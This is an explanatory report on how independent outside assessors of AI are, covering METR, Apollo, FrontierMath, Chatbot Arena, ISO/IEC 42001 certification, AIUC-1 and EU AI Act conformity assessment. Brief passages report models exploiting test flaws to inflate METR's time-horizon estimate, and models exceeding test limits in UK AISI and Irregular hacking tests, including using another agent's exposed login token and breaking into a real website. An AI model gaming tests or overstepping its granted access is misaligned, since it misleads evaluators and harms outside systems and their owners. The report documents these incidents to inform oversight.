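Evaluators disagree about whether to accept developers' money. METR relies on donations and has never taken funding from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of free tokens from them. Its donors include UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside evaluators in cash or in credits for its models, but some decline.

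| Evaluator | Money | Access to unreleased models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations and some public money; none from AI companies | By agreement with developers, with free tokens | OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol summary; companies could not veto the Frontier Risk Report |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees from the organisations it works for | By agreement with developers | OpenAI reviewed its report on the model o1 before publication |
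| Irregular, a commercial testing firm | OpenAI offers its evaluators cash or credits | By agreement with developers | OpenAI reviewed its GPT-5 assessment before publication |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers, about £66 million a year | By voluntary agreement with developers | Publishes more than other government institutes, but not everything |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers, with a much smaller budget | By voluntary agreement with developers | Public reports are limited |

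Apollo Research refuses work if the pay depends on the result. It also turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of that company. OpenAI likewise promises never to make payment depend on the result. These rules prevent developers from buying good results directly, but an evaluator can still hope that a satisfied developer will hire it again. The value of keeping the client is V in the honesty condition.

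METR avoids that problem when it comes to money, but not access. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed free use of developers' models as one of its conflicting incentives. Several developers gave METR free use of their models for its general research, even when it wasn't evaluating those models. Losing this would make the research more expensive, and losing access to unreleased models would make some of METR's most important work impossible. Barnes also wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, with some restrictions. METR's current policy forbids such donations from employees of frontier companies.

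Access also affects which models an evaluator examines. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' capabilities since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover models with publicly downloadable weights from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR also evaluates some models after their release without involving the developers, but an evaluator can't do this for a model that a company uses only internally.

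Government institutes face similar pressure. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not given the British institute access to models before release, although companies had promised the previous November to cooperate with such testing. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before and after release, but these were also voluntary. Even an institute with a guaranteed budget can lose the chance to test a developer's next model if it offends the developer, and such testing is part of why the institute exists.

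The cases of late, brief or narrow access don't show that developers punished anyone for a bad report, and there is some evidence against retaliation. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. Anthropic continued to work with METR, whose *Updates* lists a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and a review of the same section of Anthropic's next risk report in November.

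There is therefore more fear of retaliation than evidence of it. But one company's tolerance is weak evidence of how others would react, or of how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened an important release. A developer can also punish an evaluator by inviting someone else next time, without giving a reason. Fear of retaliation may make evaluators cautious even if no developer ever retaliates.

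### Should secrecy lower a developer's score?

Shlegeris describes a dilemma for assessors when a developer refuses them access. If an assessor gives its best guess about what it can't see, a developer that is doing worse than expected benefits from hiding the evidence. If the assessor marks the developer down for secrecy, developers have a reason to be open, but the score is no longer the assessor's best estimate of how safe the company is.

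AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers' safety practices, initially gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Employees who know their company deserves a better score may dismiss the assessor's other criticisms too.

Suppose developers' true security scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the staff time and exposed secrets involved in opening up to an assessor are as bad for a developer as losing 15 points. If the assessor gives every silent developer a 50, all those with a true score below 65 will stay silent. An assessor that allows for this will lower the score to 15. Developers below 30 then stay silent, and the score is accurate on average because their true average is also 15. If the assessor gives silent developers zero instead, more developers open up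 and only those below 15 stay silent, but it underrates them by 7.5 points on average.

In the example, marking developers down for secrecy halves the number that stay silent. An accurate assessor can still penalize secrecy somewhat by considering which developers have the most to hide. But real assessors don't know how much each company stands to lose by disclosing. A developer with excellent security may be especially reluctant to describe it, so its silence wouldn't be a sign of weakness. An assessor could avoid some of the confusion by publishing its best guess about safety and a separate grade for openness.

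Shlegeris also points out that assessors often base public conclusions on evidence they keep private. This lets developers share secrets they would never publish, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement. Ranking companies puts more pressure on the worst one to improve, but it also gives companies a reason to share less. This helps explain why METR avoided comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report.

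### Influence that readers could not see

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for its development, but the contract prevented Epoch AI from saying so until around the launch of OpenAI's model o3. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

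OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems as a check. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on the answers, for example by using it to choose the best version of a model. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested several innocent explanations for this result, including less computing power and a different selection of problems.

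Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath and two more OpenAI projects in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch AI has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to its data. It also discloses that it holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. None of this makes the original 25% wrong, but if readers had known about the arrangement when FrontierMath was launched, they could have asked for results on problems that OpenAI had never seen.

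The other case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers like to advertise. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

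Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that chance typically shifts each one's score by 10 points (one standard deviation). The best score will then be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the best version's lead would normally be genuine, and fresh votes after release should gradually correct the inflated part. Meta also advertised Llama 4 using the high Arena ranking of an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

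The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the paper and said it was not unfair to let one developer submit more models than another. Even if this is fair to other developers, readers of the ranking need to know how many models a developer tried to get its score. In both cases, the developer could influence a measurement without changing any results. The FrontierMath problems were as hard as Epoch AI had said, and Arena's users voted for the answers they preferred.

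### Why developers want control

Developers also have legitimate reasons to control outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest developers, argues that internal teams know their own systems best and that outsiders should complement rather than replace them. Repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may require trade secrets or infrastructure that the company can't safely share. Detailed descriptions of a model's protections could also help people get around them. The Forum therefore wants developers to bring in outsiders where that seems useful, with the timing and depth of their testing depending on the model, the risk and the outsiders' qualifications.

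The Forum suggests that a narrow check may be enough for a model far from dangerous thresholds. This would leave the developer to decide how much assessment its own model needs. The suggestion makes sense if the developer has correctly measured how far the model is from those thresholds, but an outside assessor may be needed to check that measurement.

OpenAI's playbook bases its case mainly on the difficulty of testing a modern AI system, and hardly at all on trade secrets or speed. It argues that an evaluator who uses the wrong set-up will get a misleading result. GPT-5.5, for example, did better in long hacking tests when its harness kept a condensed record of earlier work. An evaluator unaware of this could underestimate the danger. Evaluators also need to check results carefully for cheating. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about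 six once METR stopped counting successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests.

These are good reasons for developers to give evaluators technical advice and for evaluators to publish their harness, budget and checks, but they don't justify letting developers approve the conclusions. OpenAI recommends detailed disclosure subject to security and confidentiality concerns, so the developer may still decide what counts as confidential.

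Security is a more serious argument for developer control. In July 2026, UK AISI ran hacking tests with internet access and with some of the models' protections switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed and opened accounts with outside services. The institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

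Irregular made a more basic mistake by telling models they had no internet access when, because of a configuration error, they did. The name of a fictional target also matched a real web address, so an OpenAI model broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. In response to the two incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access or weaker protections. METR has also disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

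Evaluators need strict security, but these incidents don't show that developers are safer. OpenAI had its own incident with AI agents that summer, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Security concerns can justify controls on where a test runs, who may enter and how to stop it, but not limits on what an evaluator may conclude, unless publishing the conclusion would help an attacker.

An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a developer that releases several models a year can't put each one through a separate audit without delaying it. METR's Frontier Risk Report avoided part of this problem by assessing companies over a set period, independently of any release. Evaluators could examine a company's monitoring and decisions between releases, then use the short time before each release to check what had changed. The developer would still have to give them access when it had no new model to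 advertise.

Better technology could protect both sides' secrets. A developer that sees an evaluator's questions might use them to train its next model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* found that companies often decline to rule this out. In a 2026 pilot described in MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. William Isaac and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect hiding prompts from developers to matter most for hacking tests and tests by government bodies, where the questions may be dangerous or secret.

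## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove?

Most companies that sell AI products will never have METR or the UK AI Security Institute test their models. Their customers are more likely to see a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The certificate covers the management system a company uses to run its AI work.

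To meet the standard, a company has to write an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess risks, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Nexurion's guide *ISO/IEC 42001*. The company writes a statement of applicability declaring which of these controls apply to it.

A certificate means that a certifier found the company's management system met the standard within a stated scope, not that any particular model is safe. The rules for certifiers require each certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products, and bar companies from putting the certifier's mark on a product. Product certification is a separate process with its own standard, according to ISO (2025).

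The company also sets many of its own targets. Suppose its policy allows it to release a hiring tool that wrongly rejects up to 10% of qualified applicants. If staff measure the error rate at 9%, record it and get the right manager's approval, an auditor may find that the management system works as intended. A customer who would accept no more than 2% could not tell from the certificate that the tool's error rate is 9%.

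### A scope that leaves out the product

A hypothetical company, Northgate, sells two AI products. One searches office documents, and the other decides whether to pay insurance claims. Northgate's certificate gives this scope: "Development and operation of Northgate Search at the Manchester office, in accordance with statement of applicability version 2.1."

An insurer that wants to buy the claims product sees the certificate on Northgate's website. The certificate is genuine, but it gives no information about how Northgate tests the claims product or who approves its release. The certifier had to check that the scope covered all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, but this requirement doesn't oblige Northgate to certify every system it sells. Northgate must not imply that the certificate covers activities outside the scope, but an insurer that doesn't read the scope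 statement may still conclude that it covers the claims product.

Leaving out the claims product, which is more likely to have serious faults, also saves Northgate money, because the length of an audit depends on how many people do AI-related work within its scope. Sensiba, an audit firm, publishes a table of estimated audit times that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. By these estimates, if 40 people work on the search product and 60 on the claims product, auditing both would take 12 auditor days and auditing search alone would take 8.5.

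### Three years of audits

Certification runs in three-year cycles. In the first stage of the initial audit, the certifier studies the company's documents and decides whether the company is ready for the second stage. In the second stage, auditors interview staff, watch processes and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. Someone who did not take part in the audit must decide whether to issue the certificate. Before it can be certified, the company must fix any major failure to meet the standard, but for a minor failure it needs only an acceptable plan to fix it.

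Auditors return for a surveillance visit in each of the next two years. These visits don't have to cover the whole system. If the audit team leader's conclusion is favourable, the certifier can keep the certificate in force without a separate decision. In the third year, the company needs a fuller audit to renew the certificate.

The certifier agrees the audit dates with the company in advance and names the auditors so that the company can object to any of them. It may make short-notice or unannounced visits to investigate complaints or changes, but the rules don't require regular surprise visits like those EU law now requires for makers of breast implants. An AI company may also release several models between visits. Certified companies must promptly report changes that could affect the management system, but the rules give examples such as new owners, key staff and sites, not new models.

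### Who checks the certifier

A certifier can apply to an accreditation body, which checks whether the certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies can in turn join Global Accreditation Cooperation, an international organisation that helps countries accept each other's certificates. It took over this work from two older organisations on 1 January 2026 (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026). Its first members included 156 accreditation bodies, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body.

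Anthropic's certificate, announced in January 2025, is an example of this chain. The American firm Schellman issued it under accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body in the international system.

| Body | What it does | Who mainly pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier, such as Schellman | Audits the company and issues the certificate | The company |
| Accreditation body, such as ANAB | Assesses certifiers | The certifiers |
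| Global Accreditation Cooperation | Assesses and recognises accreditation bodies | Its members |

Each supervisor in the chain gets its money mainly from the bodies it supervises. This is less worrying further up the chain. An accreditation body usually has many certifiers as clients, and in many countries a certifier has no other national accreditation body to go to, so its threat to leave carries less weight than an AI company's threat to switch certifiers.

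*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is the checklist that NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, uses when a certifier applies to certify AI management systems. It reproduces the rules clause by clause. The certifier lists which of its documents meets each rule, and NABCB's assessors mark each entry as compliant or not. Assessors from accreditation bodies can also watch auditors at work. But auditors know when they are being watched, whereas those in the Gujarat experiment didn't know which of their readings an engineering college would repeat.

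Accreditation isn't compulsory for every certifier, so a customer has to check for it. BSI, the UK's national standards body, presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also has an interest in the market, because it publishes the standards in Britain and sells certification against them.

### What the rules require

Certifiers of AI management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. The clauses in NABCB's checklist are strictest about consulting. A certifier, and any company it controls, may not offer management system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on information security, data protection or risk management systems. Certifiers also can't run a client's internal audits, under any name, or contract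 out the certification audit.

The standard remedy for personal and business ties is a waiting period. Someone who has advised a company on its management system should normally wait at least two years before helping to certify it. The same wait applies if a body related to the certifier did the consulting. This is longer than the one-year wait in Sarbanes-Oxley, although that law covers people moving from the auditor to the client.

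The competence rules are less demanding. Each auditor needs university-level education or training, four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, and 24 hours of training in AI management system audits. Only one of the four years has to involve AI systems. Auditors also need previous experience of management system audits, but until the end of 2027, people may use experience with information security audits instead to qualify to lead AI audits. An auditor who meets these requirements may be well qualified to check whether a company keeps its risk register up to date, but may not be able to judge whether a test for dangerous model behaviour was sound.

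The minimum audit times are short too. In Sensiba's table, a company with 126 to 175 people working on AI needs 13 auditor days if it produces AI systems, and 17.5 if it has several roles, such as producing and using AI. For a producer with 175 such people, 13 eight-hour days come to about 36 minutes per person. Even at a hypothetical $3,000 a day, 17.5 days would cost $52,500, compared with the $300,000 to $600,000 that *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for its lowest level of assurance.

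Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit adequately without that information, the audit can't go ahead until the company provides access. This rule gives certifiers a power that METR doesn't have under its agreements with developers, but a certifier that uses it may lose the fee.

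Certifiers also need insurance or other cover, in proportion to their clients' turnover, for damage caused by failures in their certification work. This should help victims who win a case against a small certifier. Unless the insurer checks the certifier's work or raises its premiums, the cover does less to deter leniency, because the insurer bears most of the loss.

### What the rules leave in place

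The company still chooses and pays its certifier. In the honesty condition, the consulting bans reduce V, the profit at stake with each client, but the rules do little to reduce q, the added chance of losing the client after an adverse verdict. Neither standard limits how long a company can keep the same certifier.

Companies can also shop around on price. CertBetter's website (*ISO/IEC 17024:2026*) offers visitors three quotes from consultants or certifiers within 24 hours. Minimum audit times should stop a certifier from winning a contract by promising a two-day audit, but certifiers can still compete by lowering their daily rates and sending cheaper auditors. The two standards require certifiers to show that financial pressure doesn't compromise their impartiality, but set no limit on income from one client.

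Opinion shopping is also possible. An applicant must tell the certifier whether a consultant helped with its management system, but the list of required information doesn't include whether another certifier has turned it down. Certifiers must answer questions about the status of a particular certificate. They generally have to keep other client information confidential, so the applicant's customers may never hear about a failed first attempt.

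### Do certified companies perform better?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on its effects, but researchers have spent decades studying two older standards with a similar structure, ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared ISO 9001 adopters with non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster, but their total injury costs didn't fall.

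Matching makes this comparison more convincing than a comparison with the average company, but it can't rule out hidden differences. For example, a well-run company that expects to grow may be more likely to seek a certificate. Some of the extra sales may also have come from the certificate itself, since many large customers buy only from certified suppliers. A company can therefore benefit from certification without making better products.

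The evidence on ISO 14001 is closer to the question that AI customers face, because it concerns harm to other people. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, searched the literature from 1996 to 2015 and selected 94 studies that met their standards. Most found benefits, but the results varied with the outcome:

| Outcome | Studies that examined it | Studies that found an improvement |
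|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 | 14 |
| Company image and relations with outsiders | 22 | 20 |
| Waste | 19 | 16 |
| Air pollution | 16 | 10 |
| Environmental performance in general | 14 | 9 |
| Water pollution | 6 | 2 |

These counts don't show how large the improvements were, and many of the studies relied on the opinions of people with a stake in the answer. In 81% of the papers, the researchers measured environmental effects through people's perceptions. Only 14% used databases such as official records of toxic releases. Among the studies that identified their respondents, nearly three-quarters included environmental managers. These managers often ran the certified system themselves, so they would find it hard to say that it hadn't helped.

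Eleven of the studies described companies that had adopted the standard superficially, often to improve their image. In an earlier study of nine certified organisations, Boiral (2007) found that what managers said about ISO 14001 differed from what people did. Five studies in the review raised concerns about the expertise of certifiers or consultants. Some of these were about China, where researchers described certain certifiers as unscrupulous and driven by profit.

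Superficial adoption can also hide real benefits at other companies. One comparison of individual facilities found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified sites overall, but the certified sites that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly did better than uncertified ones. The certificate alone doesn't show how thoroughly a site implemented the standard, which matters more than whether the site is certified.

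Similar research on AI would need an independent measure of harm, like the pollution records. There is no comparable public record of how often AI systems from certified and uncertified companies cause harm, so researchers might again have to ask the managers.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for passing security audits, of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. DeepDelver also alleged that the company presented these auditors as based in the United States when they were Indian firms operating through American shell companies.

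The accusations rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' draft reports. ComplianceHub.Wiki says the spreadsheet covered 493 or 494 nearly identical SOC 2 reports. Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the evidence it allegedly pre-filled consisted of standard templates. Neither source establishes that the allegations are true.

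Similar wording alone would not prove fraud, since auditors commonly use templates to describe controls. Reports that also described the same tests and results for companies with different systems would be much more suspicious. A proper check would compare the reports with the auditors' working papers and the clients' systems.

No public evidence shows that the case involved ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The published allegations concern SOC 2 reports, certificates under the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and compliance with privacy laws. But Delve did market help with ISO/IEC 42001, which is among the frameworks in its product listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

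Whatever the truth about Delve, software companies that introduce clients to auditors can create an incentive problem. Suppose an audit firm earns $5,000 in profit from each client, and one software company sends it 200 clients a year. Failing one client puts only that client's $5,000 at risk. But if the software company wants all its customers to pass quickly, it may send the others elsewhere, and the audit firm could lose $1 million a year. ISO/IEC 17021-1 partly addresses this problem by listing referral commissions as a possible threat to impartiality and forbidding certifiers to market their work together with a consultancy's. Whether a software company counts as a consultancy depends on what it does for its clients. SOC 2 audits follow the accounting profession's rules instead.

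The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association with its own certification programme, responded to recent controversies over certificates by calling for more automated and continuous checks. It argues that making genuine compliance cheaper would reduce the temptation to fake it. Frequent checks could also detect a security setting changed the day after an audit. But the checking software would have to take its evidence directly from the client's systems, and someone independent of the software's seller would have to verify that it did.

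### AIUC-1 and insurance

A newer scheme, AIUC-1, tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in areas such as safety, security and reliability, according to Zeltser. Schellman was its first accredited auditor. An outside firm audits the product once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter between audits.

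AIUC-1 testing could therefore show whether Northgate's claims product can be tricked into paying a false claim, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show. If the product were in scope, testers could try to trick it, then try again three months later with newer methods. The usefulness of the result would still depend on how good the tests were and whether they covered the version that customers use.

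In 2026 the American accountants' institute and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 certification, which covers the agent's behaviour, with a SOC 2 report, which covers the company's security controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a promising step, but warned that better methods don't guarantee credible results unless the assessors are independent. Schellman sells this kind of work, so its chief executive has an interest in stricter demands for qualified assessors. That doesn't make the warning wrong, particularly as Desai also pointed out that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement.

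AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, does some of the testing and offers insurance. In the Deploy Securely podcast episode *Insuring AI in an agentic future*, its head of standards discussed how AIUC-1 affects insurance rates. Combining these roles could make AIUC stricter, because an insurer loses money when it overlooks a fault. It could also make AIUC more lenient, because if few products can meet the standard, AIUC will have few certification customers and sell little insurance.

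AIUC's incentive to be strict partly depends on how much of the insurance risk it keeps. Suppose passing a doubtful product earns AIUC an extra $15,000 and raises the chance of a $1 million claim by three percentage points. If AIUC had to pay the whole claim, leniency would cost it $30,000 on average, so it would do better to be strict. If other insurers took on 90% of the risk, leniency would cost AIUC only $3,000 on average, and it would gain $12,000 overall. Those insurers would have good reason to check AIUC's tests, but they might lack the expertise.

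Even an insurer that keeps all the risk has no financial reason to prevent harm that its policies don't cover. AIUC's investors also include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who joined its first funding round, which raised $15 million (Fortune, 2025). Customers may well use AIUC-1 to compare agents that run on Anthropic's models with agents that run on competitors' models. The investment doesn't show that AIUC favours Anthropic, but AIUC should disclose it to anyone relying on such a comparison.

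## What does the EU AI Act ask of outside assessors?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is voluntary, but a company that sells AI in the European Union must obey the EU AI Act. Most of the high-risk uses the Act lists don't require an outside assessor. Annex III covers eight areas, including hiring, education and policing, and developers can assess their own systems in all of them except biometrics, where an outside assessor is sometimes compulsory. Outside assessors are also common for AI in products like medical devices, because product law already required them.

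The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Systems on sale by then are mostly exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A developer that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment.

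### Who assesses which system

Article 43 sets out when a developer needs an outside assessor. For biometrics, this depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a developer follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Who chooses the assessor |
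|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The developer | Nobody |
| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | The developer or a notified body | The developer |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | The developer |
| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | A public market surveillance authority | The law |
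| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | Usually the developer |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the legal text. The company first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then compares its technical documentation with the rules on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it checks that it developed the software, and will monitor it after sale, as the documents describe. If everything is in order, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.

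No outsider has to read the file before the software starts screening applicants. National authorities can demand the documents later and fine the company, so a false declaration carries some risk. But if the company never tested the software on older applicants, others may not find out until someone complains.

Developers can decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. They must record their reasons and register the system, though the Omnibus cut the information they have to register. The Commission can make notified bodies compulsory in the other seven areas without new legislation. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

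### What a notified body examines

Software that detects anger in the voices of a bank's customers counts as biometric. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the developer can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can issue when standards are missing. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the software.

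Assessors at the notified body examine the developer's technical documentation and its description of its quality management system. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives them full access to the training and test data where relevant. They can require more tests, and must run their own if the developer's tests don't satisfy them. They may examine the trained model and its parameters only if every other reasonable way of checking has failed, and they have to give reasons.

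A notified body starts by reviewing documents, whereas an evaluator like METR starts by examining the model. Suppose the documents for the voice software report 90% accuracy, but the test recordings leave out a regional accent that the software often mistakes for anger. Assessors will probably confirm the 90% figure unless they notice the omission, in which case they can test that accent without seeing the model's parameters.

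If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for Annex III systems. The body must also audit the developer periodically and review changes that could affect compliance. Unlike the medical device rules that the EU adopted after the PIP implant scandal, Annex VII doesn't require surprise visits.

### AI inside products

A company that sells software for finding tumours in scans will usually need an assessment by a notified body under medical device law. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that assessment, so the company doesn't need a second one. Notified bodies for medical devices can check the added requirements if their existing designation covered certain independence and competence rules, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

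*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Germany's national accreditation body, compares the procedures in the various product laws. It found that under the original Act, assessors of some products would have examined the AI but not the developer's quality management. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus corrected this, but some assessors could then have checked the quality management without testing the AI, so the final text covers both the AI and the quality management.

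Another problem that Jacobs and colleagues identified is that AI in a product still counts as high-risk only if product law requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from outside assessment even when a failure could be fatal, so the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to the AI in them.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that adding AI to a product doesn't remove this option, as long as the manufacturer also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Machinery is now treated separately, and the Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

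### The developer still chooses and pays

The developer of the voice software can hire any notified body in the EU that is qualified for such systems, and pays its fee. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors under contract to the companies they assess. Each country supervises its own notified bodies, so the developer's choice of assessor also determines which country supervises that assessor. Before 2008, American banks could similarly pick the regulator they preferred.

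The Act makes opinion shopping harder than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A developer must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. Under Article 45, a notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. A developer can still ask several bodies about prices and likely objections before applying, and customers may never hear about a refusal.

The Omnibus added an exception to the developer's choice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, now supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems built into the largest online platforms. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The developer pays that body directly, but the body acts for the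 Commission, which can end the arrangement immediately if the work is poor.

This should reduce q, the added chance of losing the client after an adverse verdict, because the Commission gives the notified body the work. But the Omnibus doesn't explain how the Commission should pick a notified body, and it doesn't require random assignment. The exception will also cover few systems, because most Annex III uses need no outside assessment and the AI Office doesn't supervise most AI in regulated products.

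### How notified bodies qualify and lose their status

A would-be notified body applies to the notifying authority in its own country. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the steps. The applicant lists the types of AI it can assess and provides an accreditation certificate or other evidence of competence. If the authority approves, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant has a certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence.

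The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI, or do consulting that could conflict with their independence. They may use such systems if their work requires it.

The EU's general template for product laws explicitly bans pay that depends on an assessment's result, for both managers and assessors, but Article 31 of the AI Act doesn't. A notifying authority could argue that such pay breaches the Act's broader duty of impartiality, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce. Article 31 also doesn't limit how long a notified body can keep a client or how much of its income can come from one client.

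A notified body that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and its national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. If that authority fails to act, the Commission can act instead. Notified bodies also need liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. In the honesty condition, the penalties and liability raise L, the loss if exposed, though insurance shifts part of that loss to the insurer.

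The Act does less to raise p, the chance of exposure. Notifying authorities must monitor notified bodies and can demand their files, including the developers' documents. The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a sample of the tests, but the Act doesn't require authorities to do so. An authority that reads only the file might well miss the problem with the regional accent too.

### Too few assessors, and late standards

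A notified body can't get a designation until its country has an authority to grant one. Member states had until August 2025 to name that authority and another for market surveillance. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had named both, according to the Future of Life Institute. In October 2025, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation (reported in Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The association's members would do much of the assessment work, so they have an interest in faster designation, but the national delays make their warning credible.

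Harmonised standards are late as well. The European Parliament and Council cited this delay and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Until the standards are ready, developers of biometric systems can't use them to avoid an outside assessment, and manufacturers can't use them to assess the AI in their products themselves. Both then need notified bodies, which are also in short supply.

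A shortage of assessors could make them more independent in one respect, because a notified body with a long waiting list can replace a client it loses. V, the future profit from keeping that client, therefore matters less. But the body can also earn more by working faster, and governments that want products on the market may be reluctant to suspend one of the few assessors available.

### General-purpose models

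General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate rules since August 2025, and notified bodies don't assess them. The rules are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, but the Act doesn't require outsiders to do the testing.

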